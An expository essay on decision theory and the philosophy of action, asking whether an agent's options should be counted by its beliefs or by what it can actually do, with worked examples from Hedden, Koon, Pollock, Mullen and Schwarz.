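# Whether an agent's agency should be measured by its own beliefs about what it can do or by its objective opportunities

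## What options, abilities and opportunities are

In decision theory and the philosophy of action, an agent's options are the alternatives it chooses among in a given situation. Theories of rational choice rank options, moral judgements about what someone should have done presuppose them, and several measures of freedom and power count them. Each of these requires a list of options, which could be based on what the agent believes it can do or on what it can actually do, and these often differ.

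Suppose Ana is sitting in a room and believes the door is locked, but it is unlocked and she could walk out. Van Inwagen (2009) describes the reverse case in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, where John is deliberating about whether to leave a room and does not know that its door is locked. Ana has one option (staying) and John has two if we count by their beliefs, but Ana has two and John has one if we count by the facts.

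### Agents, abilities and opportunities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. On one common view, something an agent does is an act if it is intentional under at least one description. If you turn on a light and this alerts a burglar, you have performed a single act, which is intentional as turning on the light but not as alerting the burglar. Some philosophers deny that acting requires intentions, and attribute agency to simple organisms that have no mental representations and therefore no beliefs about what they can do.

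The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. The power to speak French is an ability on this definition, but the power to understand French is not, because understanding a sentence is not normally something one does. Abilities can be general or specific. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, since everything she needs is in place. If she is miles from the nearest court with no racquet, she has only the general ability. She lacks the opportunity to serve, meaning the external circumstances that would let her exercise that ability. John, likewise, has the general ability to walk through doorways but no opportunity to do it, while Ana has both.

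On the traditional account, someone has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This seems right for Ana and John, but a good golfer sometimes tries to sink a short putt and misses, even though she has the ability to sink it. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, proposes instead that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of possible situations. On this view, a single failure does not show that the golfer lacks the ability, and abilities can come in degrees.

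An agent's beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. Ana, for example, might have a credence of 0.8 that the door is locked. Self-efficacy is psychologists' term for an agent's belief about whether it can carry out a course of action, and a person may have low self-efficacy for something she would in fact do well. An agent must be aware of a possibility before it can have either kind of belief about it. It is aware of a possibility if it can take that possibility into account in a decision without first learning or discovering anything. Ana is aware that the door might be unlocked, however unlikely she thinks it. But if there is also a hatch under the carpet, and the idea of a hatch couldn't occur to her until she lifted the carpet, she has no credence about the hatch, high or low. Steele and Stefánsson call this limited awareness in *Beyond Uncertainty*.

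### Options in fact and options as the agent sees them

An option is something an agent can do, but "can" has several senses. In one sense, a pianist can play the piano even when there is no piano in the building. In another, a person with a prior engagement can't accept an invitation, though nothing physical stops her. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) picks out the sense that matters for choice by comparing a person falling from a helicopter with a hiker at a junction. The falling person will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, while the hiker's turn left or right depends on her beliefs and desires and on the decision they lead to. Schwarz counts a decision as available to an agent if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it, and says that an agent can do something if some available decision would bring it about. The agent's objective options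 are the acts she can do in this sense.

This definition depends very little on Ana's actual beliefs. She will not in fact decide to leave, but if she believed the door was open and wanted to go, she would decide to leave and get out. Leaving is therefore an objective option for her. It is not one for John, because he would not get through the door whatever he decided.

A subjective option is an alternative as the agent represents it when deliberating. In Schwarz's example, a walker eats a berry from a shrub. It is a blueberry, but for all she knows it might be a poisonous tutsan berry. When she deliberates, her option has to be something like "eating a berry from this shrub", because "eating a blueberry" leaves out the risk of poisoning, which she ought to weigh.

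Some philosophers reverse the order of explanation, starting from options rather than abilities. *The Agentive Modalities* (2013) takes the decision theorist's notion of an option as primitive and uses it to explain what agents can do.

### Expected utility and the two oughts

Once a list of options is in place, decision theory has a standard rule for ranking them. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an option X is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes O, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about given X:

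EU(X) = Σ U(O) × Cr(O | X), summed over all the outcomes O

Suppose that getting out is worth 10 to Ana, that walking over only to find the door locked is worth −1, and that staying in her chair is worth 0. With a credence of 0.2 that the door is unlocked, she gets:

EU(try the handle) = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2

EU(stay seated) = 1 × 0 = 0

So Ana should try the handle, even though she thinks she will probably fail. (This is the formula of evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory instead uses her credence about what would happen if she chose X, and the two agree in Ana's case.) It matters that the option is trying the handle, for the same reason as with the berry. If the option were "leaving the room", her credence in getting out given that option would be 1 and its expected utility would be 10, so her doubt about the lock would not affect the calculation.

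What Ana *subjectively* ought to do depends on her own beliefs and desires, while what she *objectively* ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not. In *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*, Sepielli (2012) gives the example of James, who reasonably believes that a pill will cure him when it will in fact kill him. James subjectively ought to take the pill, but objectively he ought not to. Two people who make these two judgements need not disagree, because they are using "ought" in different senses. Sepielli adds that there are several subjective oughts, which can be based on the agent's beliefs, its credences, or its evidence.

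What an agent subjectively ought to do can differ from her best guess about what she objectively ought to do. In an example from Sepielli, a gamble has a 0.51 chance of a value of 100 and a 0.49 chance of a value of −1,000,000, while a safe act is certain to have a value of 99. The gamble is more likely to turn out best, but its expected value is −489,949, and the agent surely ought to choose the safe act. Schwarz's *The Mystery of Agency* retells a medical case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, is treating a patient with a minor skin condition. One drug would relieve the symptoms. Of two other drugs, one would cure the patient completely and one would kill him, and Jill cannot find out which is which. She ought to give the drug that relieves the symptoms, although she is certain that one of the other two would be better.

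*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) uses the objective ought to identify the best decision, the one an ideal observer would hope for, and the subjective ought to identify the most sensible decision given the evidence. On this view, departing from the subjective ought is a kind of internal failure by the agent.

But each of them ranks a list of options without determining which options belong on it. Schwarz illustrates the difficulty in *Objects of Choice* with an agent who believes her options are A and B, when they are actually A and C. B and C each have a higher expected utility than A. It seems wrong to tell her to do C, since she doesn't know she can, but it also seems wrong to tell her to do B, since she can't.

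### Choices that unfold in steps

When an agent acts repeatedly, theorists often model its situation as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states the world may be in, a set of actions available in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. Most versions add a reward for each step. The process is named after the mathematician Andrey Markov because it assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

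Ana's room can be modelled as a very small process with two states, "inside" and "outside". The actions available inside are pushing the door and waiting. Suppose the door sticks, so that a push gets her out with probability 0.7, while waiting always leaves her inside. A person whose policy is to push until the door opens has a 0.7 chance of being outside after one step and a 0.91 chance after two, while a person whose policy is to wait has no chance. The process is the same for both of them. It includes the effects each action would have, but not the effects the agent expects. To represent Ana's mistake, a modeller has to add it separately, for instance as a second set of transition probabilities that she believes in, or as her credences about which state she is in.

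### Three candidate answers

One way to measure an agent's options, or how much agency it has, is to count what it believes it can do. On this view, Ana has only one option, because she believes the door is locked, and John has two. An agent can therefore gain options by being told a lie and lose them by being told the truth.

Another approach is to count what is in fact open to the agent. Ana can leave and John can't, whatever they believe. On this view Jill can cure her patient, because one of the two dangerous drugs is the cure, and she would cure him if she decided to give the drug in that package.

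Jill's case also illustrates a third possibility, effective ability, which is what an agent would bring about if she pursued a goal with the information, skill and time she has. Jill correctly believes that she can cure the patient, but she doesn't know how. If she tried for a complete cure, she would have to guess between two packages, with a 50% chance of curing him and a 50% chance of killing him. Ana's effective ability depends on how she would try to leave. If she would try the handle just in case, she can effectively leave. If she would phone the caretaker and wait an hour, she can effectively be out in an hour but not in five minutes, even though the door is open the whole time.

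An answer could also combine the two views, for example by counting an act as an option only if the agent can do it and believes it can. Ana and John would then have one option each.

### Four jobs for a notion of options

Philosophers and social scientists use lists of options for different purposes. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, gives three roles for the subjective ought: guiding action, supporting praise and blame, and predicting how an ideally rational agent would behave. Koon takes these roles from the philosopher Brian Hedden, whose constraints on options tie them to both ability and belief. Lists of options are also used to measure how much agency or power someone has, a fourth role that comes mostly from outside the theory of rational choice.

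Guidance has to be possible to follow. Koon points out that if abilities did not limit options, what people subjectively ought to do would sometimes be impossible. John, for example, cannot follow the instruction "leave the room". But an agent who is deliberating alone must also be able to work out the guidance for itself. "Walk out, it's open" is excellent advice to Ana from someone who has checked the lock. She could not have worked that out from her chair, though she could have worked out that she should try the handle.

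An observer who wants to predict what John will do next needs to know what John believes. He thinks he can leave, so if he wants to, he will get up and go to the door. To predict where John will be in ten minutes, the observer also needs to know about the lock, because it determines whether he gets out. So even when the only purpose is prediction, the right list of options depends on what the observer is trying to predict.

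It is less clear whether praise and blame depend on what an agent could do or on what she believed. Van Inwagen argues that the judgement that someone should not have done a thing implies that she was able to do something else. On this view blame depends on the facts about her situation, and nobody can fairly blame John for failing to leave. Koon's opening example suggests that beliefs matter instead. A passer-by in Times Square watches a stranger pull out a gun and aim it at the people around him. The stranger is an actor and the gun is a prop, so a shout of warning would only ruin the take. Koon nevertheless holds that it would be reprehensible for the passer-by, who knows nothing of the film, to stay silent. Suppose also that Ana hears someone in the corridor calling for help and stays where she is because she wrongly thinks the door is locked. Many people would excuse her even though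 she could have helped, or would blame her only for not checking.

Measuring agency requires deciding which changes should raise the measure. If someone unlocks a prisoner's door without telling him, the number of options he has rises at once, but the number he believes he has stays the same. His effective ability rises only if he would test the door. The political scientist Dowding treats the economist Amartya Sen's "capabilities", the things a person is able to do or be, as reducible to individual power. To measure them, Dowding relies on Peter Morriss's distinction between ability and ableness, roughly what a person could do given the means and what she can do with the means she has. Researchers on artificial agents have their own measure, empowerment, which they express in bits.

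An answer that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another. A friend who wants to know whether Ana will come to dinner should find out whether she believes the door is locked, while an inspector who wants to know whether she is a captive has to check whether it actually is.

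## A hiker who doubts she can cross a creek

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes a hiker called Jane who comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, walk upstream to look for an easier crossing, or turn back. Fording includes reaching the other side, and it has the highest expected utility of the things she can do, because she could then carry on without a detour. But the water reaches mid-thigh, and Jane seriously doubts she can get across.

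Hedden denies that Jane ought, in the subjective sense, to ford the creek. Yet if we list everything she can do, fording has the highest expected utility. Hedden concludes that the list should not include fording.

### How her doubt drops out of the calculation

Some invented figures show what goes wrong. Suppose that crossing is worth 10 to Jane, that being swept away is worth −20, that going upstream is worth 6 and that turning back is worth 0. Given that Jane fords the creek, she is certain to be on the other side, because that is what fording means. So:

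EU(ford) = 1 × 10 + 0 × (−20) = 10

Fording scores 10 whether Jane thinks her chance of success is 99% or 1%. Deciding to ford is different, because she can decide to ford and still be swept away. If p is her credence that she would get across if she decided to, then:

EU(decide to ford) = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Deciding to ford scores higher than going upstream, which scores 6, only if p is above 26/30, or about 0.87. If Jane's credence is 0.9, deciding to ford scores 7 and she should wade in. If it is 0.7, deciding to ford scores 1 and she should go upstream. Ana's option had to be "trying the handle" rather than "leaving the room" for the same reason.

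Pollock (2002) had already noticed the problem in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*. Suppose you are choosing between going to a film and staying at home with a book. You would enjoy the film more, but you can only get there by bus, and there is a 50% chance that the drivers are on strike. The expected value of going to the film is calculated on the assumption that you go, so the chance of a strike doesn't affect it. Pollock argues that ranking ordinary actions this way makes sense only if we assume "action omnipotence", meaning that the agent can infallibly perform every action being ranked.

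Hedden presents the creek as a counterexample to a definition of options that he finds in the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis. In the blog post *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz replies that fording is not an option on Lewis's definition. Lewis requires an agent's options to be the most detailed propositions she can make true at will, and to form a partition, which means that they exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Fording the creek is roughly trying to ford it and being strong enough to succeed. If that is one of Jane's options, her alternatives should be equally detailed, so they should also include her being strong enough. No option then covers the possibility that she is too weak, and none can be added to cover it, because she can't make herself too weak at will. The options don't form a partition, so fording isn't one of them. But the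 same reasoning rules out Jane's other options, and Schwarz concludes that on Lewis's definition people in many situations have no options.

### Three constraints on a list of options

Hedden proposes three constraints on options and defends each by appeal to guidance, blame and prediction, his three roles for the subjective ought.

Under the ability constraint, something is an option for an agent only if she can do it. The proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but there is no sense in which anyone ought to make it true now. Telling people to do the impossible is poor guidance. Nobody deserves criticism for failing to do it, and nobody would predict that a rational person will do it.

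According to the belief constraint, Jane must also believe that she can ford the creek. She is in no position to know that she can, so she is in no position to know that she ought to. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for going upstream, and an observer who knew what she believed and wanted would not expect her to wade in.

The supervenience constraint says that an agent's options depend only on her mental state, so two agents with the same beliefs and desires always have the same options. Hedden argues for it by imagining Twin Jane, who has the same beliefs and desires as Jane and stands at a creek of her own, but is unable to ford it. The best thing she can do is go home. If options were simply abilities, Jane ought to ford her creek and Twin Jane ought to go home, but neither could work out which applied to her. If both went home, Jane would deserve criticism and Twin Jane would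 not, even though they had reasoned in the same way and done the same thing. We would also have to predict that Jane will walk into the water while Twin Jane goes home.

The constraints rule out counting by the facts, counting by beliefs, and combining the two:

| What counts as an option | Ability | Belief | Supervenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the agent can do | satisfied | violated | violated |
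| Whatever she believes she can do | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Whatever she knows she can do | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| The decisions she can make | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied, according to Hedden |

The combined view fails in a variation on the twins case. Suppose both women are confident that they can cross. Jane knows that she can, but Twin Jane is wrong, so fording is an option only for Jane. Twin Jane cannot tell that fording is not one of her options.

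Hedden's solution is that an agent's options are exactly the decisions she can make at the time. Jane can decide to ford the creek, go upstream or turn back, and expected utility ranks these decisions instead of the acts themselves.

For this to satisfy all three constraints, the decisions open to someone must depend only on her mental state. Hedden's main example of such a theory is the philosopher Michael Bratman's, which holds that you can make any decision that you don't believe would be ineffective. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum to decide now to drink a mild toxin in an hour. You get the money once you have decided, whether or not you go on to drink. It seems that you can't win it, because you expect to change your mind once you have the money. On Bratman's view, Jane can decide to ford the creek, since she only doubts that she would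 get across. If she were convinced that she would fail, she couldn't decide to ford it. Other theories also take desires into account, so that a person with a deep enough aversion to murder can't decide to commit one. On any of these theories, agents with the same beliefs and desires can make the same decisions, and an agent who knows her own mind can tell which decisions those are.

### Whether anyone can be sure of deciding or trying

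Pollock had considered treating decisions as the options but rejected the idea. An addicted smoker may be unable to decide to stop, even if he says he has decided. People also decide to go to the grocery store and then never get round to it, which lowers the expected value of deciding to go but seems irrelevant to whether they should go. And a decision can have effects that the act would not have. Pollock imagines that deciding to run for Congress would make his wife angry, while actually running would not, because she would get caught up in the excitement. He thinks it is wrong to judge running by the effects of deciding to run.

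Hedden counts the same feature as an advantage. Suppose you would like to skip church tomorrow, but you believe that God punishes people who decide to stay away and spares those who forget or oversleep. If staying home counts as an option, it may score well because you think that if you did stay home, it would probably be by oversleeping. Deciding to stay home scores badly, and Hedden thinks this is the right result. This seems correct as guidance, since someone deliberating can't choose to oversleep by accident. But Pollock's example is about whether running for Congress would be good, not whether to decide now to run.

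Pollock argues that trying, like deciding, is not infallible, because people can't always try. In another of his examples, you will get $10 if you wiggle your left index finger in ten minutes and $100 if you wiggle your right one, which is currently paralysed and may not recover in time. If the options are trying to move one finger or the other, trying to move the right one is worth $100 times the probability that it would work, so it is the better choice if that probability is above 0.1. But if you believe that a wooden block has burned to ash, you can't even try to paint it red, although the block may be safe and someone else could paint it. You may also lose the means to try during the delay that always separates a decision from the act. Pollock concludes that no action is infallible, so a decision theory restricted to infallible actions would have nothing to rank.

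His repair is to keep ordinary actions on the list and change how they are scored:

expected utility(A) = P(can try A) × [EV(try A) − EV(nil | can try A)]

Here EV is the ordinary expected value and "nil" means doing none of the alternatives. The formula starts from the value of trying because a failed attempt can do harm, such as pulling a back muscle while levering at a boulder. Pollock explains the subtraction with an example in which you get $10 whatever you do. Action A would bring you another $10, but there is only a 50% chance you will be able to try it. Action B will bring you another $1 for certain. A is the better choice, but multiplying each total by the chance of being able to try the action gives 0.5 × 20 = 10 for A and 11 for B. Subtracting the guaranteed $10 first gives 5 for A and 1 for B.

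Pollock proves that ranking actions by this formula is equivalent to ranking conditional policies of the form "try A if you can try A" by their expected value. Suppose Jane's credence that she would get across is 0.9, so that trying is worth 7, and that standing on the bank is worth 0. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that a ranger will close the crossing before she steps in. Fording then scores 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, which is less than the 6 for going upstream. This assumes that she does nothing if the ranger closes the crossing. If she could still go upstream, she should adopt the policy "ford if you can, otherwise go upstream", which would be worth 5.6 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.8. Pollock mentions such two-branch policies, but his formula for scoring single actions does not include them.

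### Certainty and control

Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, agrees with Hedden that options are normally decisions, but argues that believing you can do something is not enough to make it an option. Imagine two levers that each pay $100 when pulled. Lever a always works, but you think there is a 50% chance that lever b will jam. You should choose lever a, yet "pull lever a" and "pull lever b" both have an expected utility of 100, because pulling a lever implies that it moves. The problem remains if you think the chance of a jam is only 1% and so believe that you can pull lever b. Mullen concludes that an agent must be certain that she can take each of her options. She can ignore a risk that would prevent all of them equally, such as a heart attack, because it doesn't affect the comparison.

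People can be certain and wrong, so some of the options on this list may be things the agent can't do. Mullen accepts this and drops the ability constraint on options. He keeps the principle that "ought" implies "can" by changing the rule for choosing, so that the agent ought to do as much as she can of her best option. If fording the creek were someone's best option and she could only get as far as deciding to do it, she ought to decide to do it. If she couldn't even decide, there would be nothing she ought to do.

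Douglas Portmore defines an agent's options in terms of her control. In *What Are Our Options?* he proposes that her options at a time are the actions, or sets of actions, that she can secure at that time. *Opting for the Best* describes options as the events over which we have the relevant kind of control. This control must be complete rather than partial, and we must exercise it at a moment rather than over a stretch of time.

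This matters most when an agent's later choices may spoil her plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) discusses Professor Procrastinate, who has been asked to comment on a student's paper. It would be best if she agreed and wrote the comments, second best if she declined, and worst if she agreed and didn't write them, which is what would happen if she agreed. Possibilists hold that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists hold that she ought to decline, because she wouldn't write the comments if she agreed. On Portmore's view, agreeing and writing the comments isn't one of her options today if no intention she could form today would ensure that she writes them. Hedden discusses a similar case and also concludes that the professor ought to decide to decline, but his reason is that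 she believes she would procrastinate. On his view, she ought to decline even if she is wrong about this, though she may deserve criticism if she formed the belief on poor evidence.

The two views also differ on the creek case. Whether Jane can secure a crossing depends on her strength and the current, and her doubts matter only if they would affect what she does. If forming the intention to cross would be enough to get her to the other side, she can secure a crossing even while believing that she can't. If the outcome also depends on a chance surge of water, her control is presumably only partial and crossing is not an option for her.

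### Hidden interveners

Hedden's view requires that the decisions a person can make depend only on her mental state. A well-known type of example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggests otherwise. Suppose a demon is secretly monitoring Jane's brain and will strike her down if she is about to decide to ford the creek. She has the same beliefs and desires as a hiker with no demon, and she feels free to decide to ford the creek, but she can't make that decision.

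Hedden replies that decision theory does not apply to people in this position. If the blocked decision looks best, Jane can't make it, so it is not true that she ought to. It is also not true that she ought to make some other decision, because the others look worse. So there is nothing she ought to do. Hedden says that for agents to whom the rational ought does apply, options still depend only on beliefs and desires.

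Koon objects that this excuses too many people. In Koon's example, a gambler can invest his savings, spend them on lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would stop him if he were about to choose the woodchipper, but doesn't care what he does with his money. He buys the tickets. The angel has removed one of his options without his knowledge, but he still ought to have invested, and we can criticise him for not doing so. Koon reports that Hedden later narrowed the exemption to cases where the intervener blocks the option that looks best. Koon then replaces the angel with an imp who blocks only the decision to invest. Jumping into the woodchipper would still be gravely irrational, so decision theory must apply to this gambler too.

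Schwarz is more sympathetic to setting these cases aside. In one of his examples, a demon makes you decide to turn right whenever you are about to decide to turn left, and vice versa. If you are rational and have good reason to turn left, you will end up deciding to turn right, which has the lower expected utility. Schwarz would rather restrict decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions than give up the principle that rational agents choose the best option. But he points out that this restriction doesn't save Hedden's claim about decisions. If a demon could prevent someone from deciding, then which decisions a person can make depends partly on facts outside her mind, even if no such demon has ever existed.

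Excluding people who are actually under surveillance also does not solve the problem for people who only suspect they are. Mullen describes Brenda, who thinks a demon might strike her down just as she is about to decide to ford a creek. The expected utility of deciding to ford ignores that danger, because if she does decide, the demon has not stopped her. Jane's doubt about the current dropped out of the calculation in the same way. Mullen's solution is to give Brenda an unusual option, the conditional "if she were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to ford it". This resembles Pollock's conditional policies, with deciding in place of trying. The same problem can arise without demons, since a person with a phobia of water might be unsure whether she could bring herself to decide to swim.

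### Koon's argument against supervenience

Koon goes on to argue that the ability and supervenience constraints can't both be true, whether options are decisions, bodily movements or anything else. To give supervenience its best chance, Koon weakens it so that options may depend on the agent's whole internal mental state and not just her beliefs and desires. Applied to Jane, the argument runs as follows:

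1. There could be someone in exactly the same mental state as Jane who dies an instant later, for example because a bus she hasn't seen is about to hit her.
2. Acting takes time, and so does deciding. This duplicate therefore can't carry out any of the options she seems to have.
3. By the ability constraint, the duplicate has no options.
4. So it is possible for someone to be in the same mental state as Jane and have no options.
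5. By the supervenience constraint, Jane has no options that a mental duplicate of hers would lack.
6. So Jane has no options.

The same reasoning applies to every agent at every time, except perhaps a godlike being that could act instantly. A hidden demon would work as well as the bus, provided it was ready to block every decision the duplicate might make.

Since people obviously do have options, we have to reject one of the constraints. Koon keeps the ability constraint, because without it people would be at fault for not curing cancer, and anyone who died unexpectedly would be at fault for not carrying out her best option after her death. So Koon rejects supervenience and concludes that options depend partly on the world outside the agent's mind.

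A defender of Hedden might reply that the dying duplicate is another agent to whom decision theory doesn't apply. This reply is more plausible here than for the gambler with the angel, because the duplicate can't do anything at all and there is nothing to criticise her for. But whether decision theory applies to Jane would then depend on whether a bus is coming, which is not a fact about her mind, so who has options would again depend partly on the outside world.

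According to Koon, supervenience seemed attractive because we really want options to be transparent, meaning that an agent always believes she has the options she has and never believes she has an option she lacks. If options were transparent, supervenience would follow. Two people in the same mental state have the same beliefs about their options, so if their options differed, at least one of them would be wrong about her own.

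Koon argues that the trouble in the twins case comes entirely from Twin Jane's mistake. If she falsely believes that she can ford the creek, she is wrong about what she ought to do. We would expect her to wade in and fail, although the best thing she can do is go home. If she did go home, she would escape criticism for passing up what she thought was the better choice. All of this would be true even if Jane had never existed, so comparing the twins gives no separate support to supervenience.

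Transparency is also impossible if options require abilities, because what you are able to do depends on what is about to happen, and nobody has infallible beliefs about that. The gambler with the imp couldn't have invested, so on Koon's view, if he freely buys lottery tickets, he has chosen the best option he had, even though he thought he was passing up a better one. He still seems to deserve criticism, and Koon admits that the ability constraint makes it hard to say why. One suggestion is to separate blame from ability, so that someone can be blameworthy even when she has done what she ought to do.

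### What survives of the subjective view

Koon's argument does not change the original verdict about the creek. Jane's options must still leave open whether she gets across, and the ranking must still use her own credence that she will. If that credence is 0.5, deciding to ford scores −5 and she should go upstream, even though she would have crossed safely.

Without supervenience, though, there is less reason to insist that options are decisions. Koon proposes instead that options are combinations of very small bodily movements and mental acts, with each combination specifying everything the agent consciously controls over a short interval. On this view, Jane can step into the water, but "ford the creek" is too coarse to be an option. Koon argues that people often know which simple movements they can make at least as well as they know which decisions they can make. The drawback is an enormous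 number of options, since stepping off with the left foot and stepping off with the right are different ones.

Koon notes that Hedden himself gave up the belief constraint in 2015, because it can't deal with someone who believes, but isn't certain, that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon. If forced to choose, Koon would replace it with a constraint based on evidence, under which an act is an option only if the agent ought to believe she can do it. A hiker who doubted that she could cross the creek because she had ignored a depth marker beside her could then be at fault for not crossing. But Koon would rather keep both constraints and attach them to different oughts, one relative to the agent's beliefs and the other to her evidence.

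Mullen keeps the list of options entirely subjective by giving up the ability constraint on options. Jane and a mental duplicate who is being watched by a demon then have the same list. But they may differ in what they ought to do, because Mullen's rule requires each of them to do only as much of her best option as she can, and that depends on the facts.

None of these lists was designed to measure how much agency someone has, and a list of decisions would measure it badly. Jane and Twin Jane can make the same decisions, so counting decisions would give them the same score, although only Jane can cross the creek.

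## A marksman with more options than he can describe

Jane can name everything she is considering at the creek: fording it, walking upstream and turning back. An experienced marksman aiming at a distant target can't do the same. He has very fine control over how he holds his rifle, and he adjusts his posture and the direction of the barrel to suit the wind and the rifle's quality. The example comes from a 1968 paper by Richard Jeffrey, and Schwarz returns to it repeatedly in *Objects of Choice*. In effect, he is choosing among thousands of combinations of forces in his joints. If he can set the barrel to any of 100 horizontal and 100 vertical positions, he has 10,000 ways of aiming, and he could describe almost none of them.

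The marksman believes he can do only a few things, such as shoot at the target or lower the rifle, but the list of things he can in fact do is enormous. Someone might object that he only chooses to aim at the target, and that an automatic process then sets his joints. Schwarz replies that the direction of the rifle is voluntary, because the marksman's goals and his information about the wind explain it. The marksman needn't think to himself that he prefers one angle to another. People rarely calculate expected utilities consciously, and Schwarz takes decision theory to be about which available option best fits an agent's goals and information, whatever the agent consciously thinks.

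### Fitting the agent's list to the facts

A complete description of one of the marksman's objective options would include everything that would be true if he chose it, such as exactly where the bullet would land. Nobody knows all this in advance, so a subjective option has to be an incomplete description of the act. Schwarz proposes three conditions on these descriptions.

The Ability condition resembles Hedden's ability constraint, under which a description is an option only if some available decision would make it true. A hiker who can turn left or right at a junction does not have "lifting off into the sky" as an option.

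Conversely, the Cover condition requires that for anything the agent can make true, the list include an option that would make it true if she chose it. A list that contained only "turn left" would fail, because the hiker can also turn right. This condition gives the marksman thousands of options.

Maximality prevents double counting by excluding any option that another option implies. If you can raise your left hand or your right hand, "raising a hand" does not count as a third option.

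These conditions don't specify how much detail a description should contain. If the walker doesn't know what is growing on the shrub, "eating a blueberry" is too specific, but "eating something" is too vague because it doesn't distinguish eating the berry from eating a cracker out of her bag.

### Two kinds of certainty

One way to set the level of detail is to require certainty, and Schwarz considers two versions of this requirement. Modal Certainty allows a description onto the list only if the agent has a credence of 1 that she can make it true. Mullen's requirement was much the same. Deliberational Certainty allows a description only if the agent could rationally reach a credence of 1 that it is true merely by making a decision. This second version fits the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that someone who decides to raise her arm normally knows, without watching, that it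 will go up.

Both conditions exclude "eating a blueberry" when there is one berry and you don't know what it is. They differ when there are two berries and you know that one is a blueberry and the other a poisonous tutsan berry, but not which is which. "Eating the blueberry" then passes Modal Certainty, because you can take either berry and so can be certain that you can eat the blueberry. But it fails Deliberational Certainty, because no decision you could make would leave you certain that you were about to eat the blueberry.

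Deliberational Certainty gives the better result here. Suppose the blueberry is worth 5 to you, the tutsan berry −50 and eating neither 0. If "eating the blueberry" counts as an option, it scores 5 and ranks best. But you would have to pick a berry without knowing which is which, and picking either one scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−50) = −22.5, so you ought to eat neither.

Modal Certainty also counts acts the agent can't perform as options, if she is certain she can perform them. In the blog post *What Are Our Options?* (not Portmore's work of the same title), Schwarz imagines an agent who falsely believes she can fly. If her options depend only on her beliefs about what she can do, decision theory might imply that she should fly.

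### Three problems

Schwarz finds three problems with any list that has to satisfy all these conditions.

The evidence problem is that both certainty conditions require a credence of 1 in things that might be false. You are almost sure you can raise your arm, but your muscles might have just stopped working. Even this small doubt can distort the ranking. If you dread paralysis, "raising my arm" may score higher than keeping still merely because it implies that you are not paralysed.

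The cover problem is that a description has to be both vague enough for the agent to be certain of it and specific enough to pick out one act. The marksman can be fairly sure that he can shoot at the target, but that description fits all 10,000 ways of aiming. A description of the barrel's exact angle would pick out one of them, but he couldn't tell whether the barrel was at that angle.

A subjective theory is supposed to work from the agent's own point of view, but what she can make true always depends partly on facts outside her mind. This is the ability problem, which also came up with Koon's unseen bus.

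Treating options as decisions doesn't solve these problems. Deciding to shoot at the target doesn't distinguish the marksman's choice from thousands of others. Perhaps he instead decides to set his joints in one exact configuration. But suppose someone offered him a prize for deciding on a particular configuration, specified in numbers. If that decision were one of his options, he would be irrational not to win the prize. Schwarz thinks this is clearly wrong, since rationality doesn't require the marksman to know which numbers correspond to which movements.

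### Jeffrey's gambles

Jeffrey had faced a similar problem about learning. On the standard model, someone who learns something becomes certain of a proposition. But glancing at a grey sky doesn't make you certain that it is cloudy, and "it looks cloudy" leaves out most of the detail you saw. Jeffrey proposed that an experience can give a set of propositions new probabilities, for example 0.9 for "cloudy" and 0.1 for "clear". In *Newly published*, a blog post about the paper, Schwarz says the problem of options is in many respects a mirror image of this one.

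Jeffrey treated choices in the same way. A choice gives new probabilities to a set of propositions about what will happen, and those probabilities represent the option. One way of holding the rifle might give a 0.70 probability of a hit and 0.30 of a miss, and a slightly different grip 0.69 and 0.31. The marksman doesn't have to be certain of anything. Jeffrey called such options "probabilistic acts" in *The Logic of Decision*. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, quotes the passage in which Jeffrey applies this idea to trying. When there is one good outcome and one bad one, the agent is trying to bring about the good one. If choosing to try would make the good outcome's probability very close to 1, we may say she believes it is in her power to bring it about.

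Schwarz thinks there is something deeply right about this, but objects that Jeffrey doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. Imagine a robot that can send its motors a signal that normally moves it to the left. The signal has no effect if there is a wall in the way, and works half the time if the floor is slippery. A programmer could give the robot this rule:

P(moves left) = Cr(no wall and not slippery) + 0.5 × Cr(no wall and slippery)

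If the robot is certain that there is no wall and has a credence of 0.4 that the floor is slippery, its option is to move left with probability 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. If it then learns that the floor is slippery, the probability falls to 0.5. The rule gives sensible answers in these cases, but it is useless if the obstacle is a strong wind or a loose wheel. The robot needs to discover for itself when the signal works and revise its view as it learns more. To do this, it needs a way to represent the choice separately from its results, but Jeffrey's model represents only the resulting probabilities.

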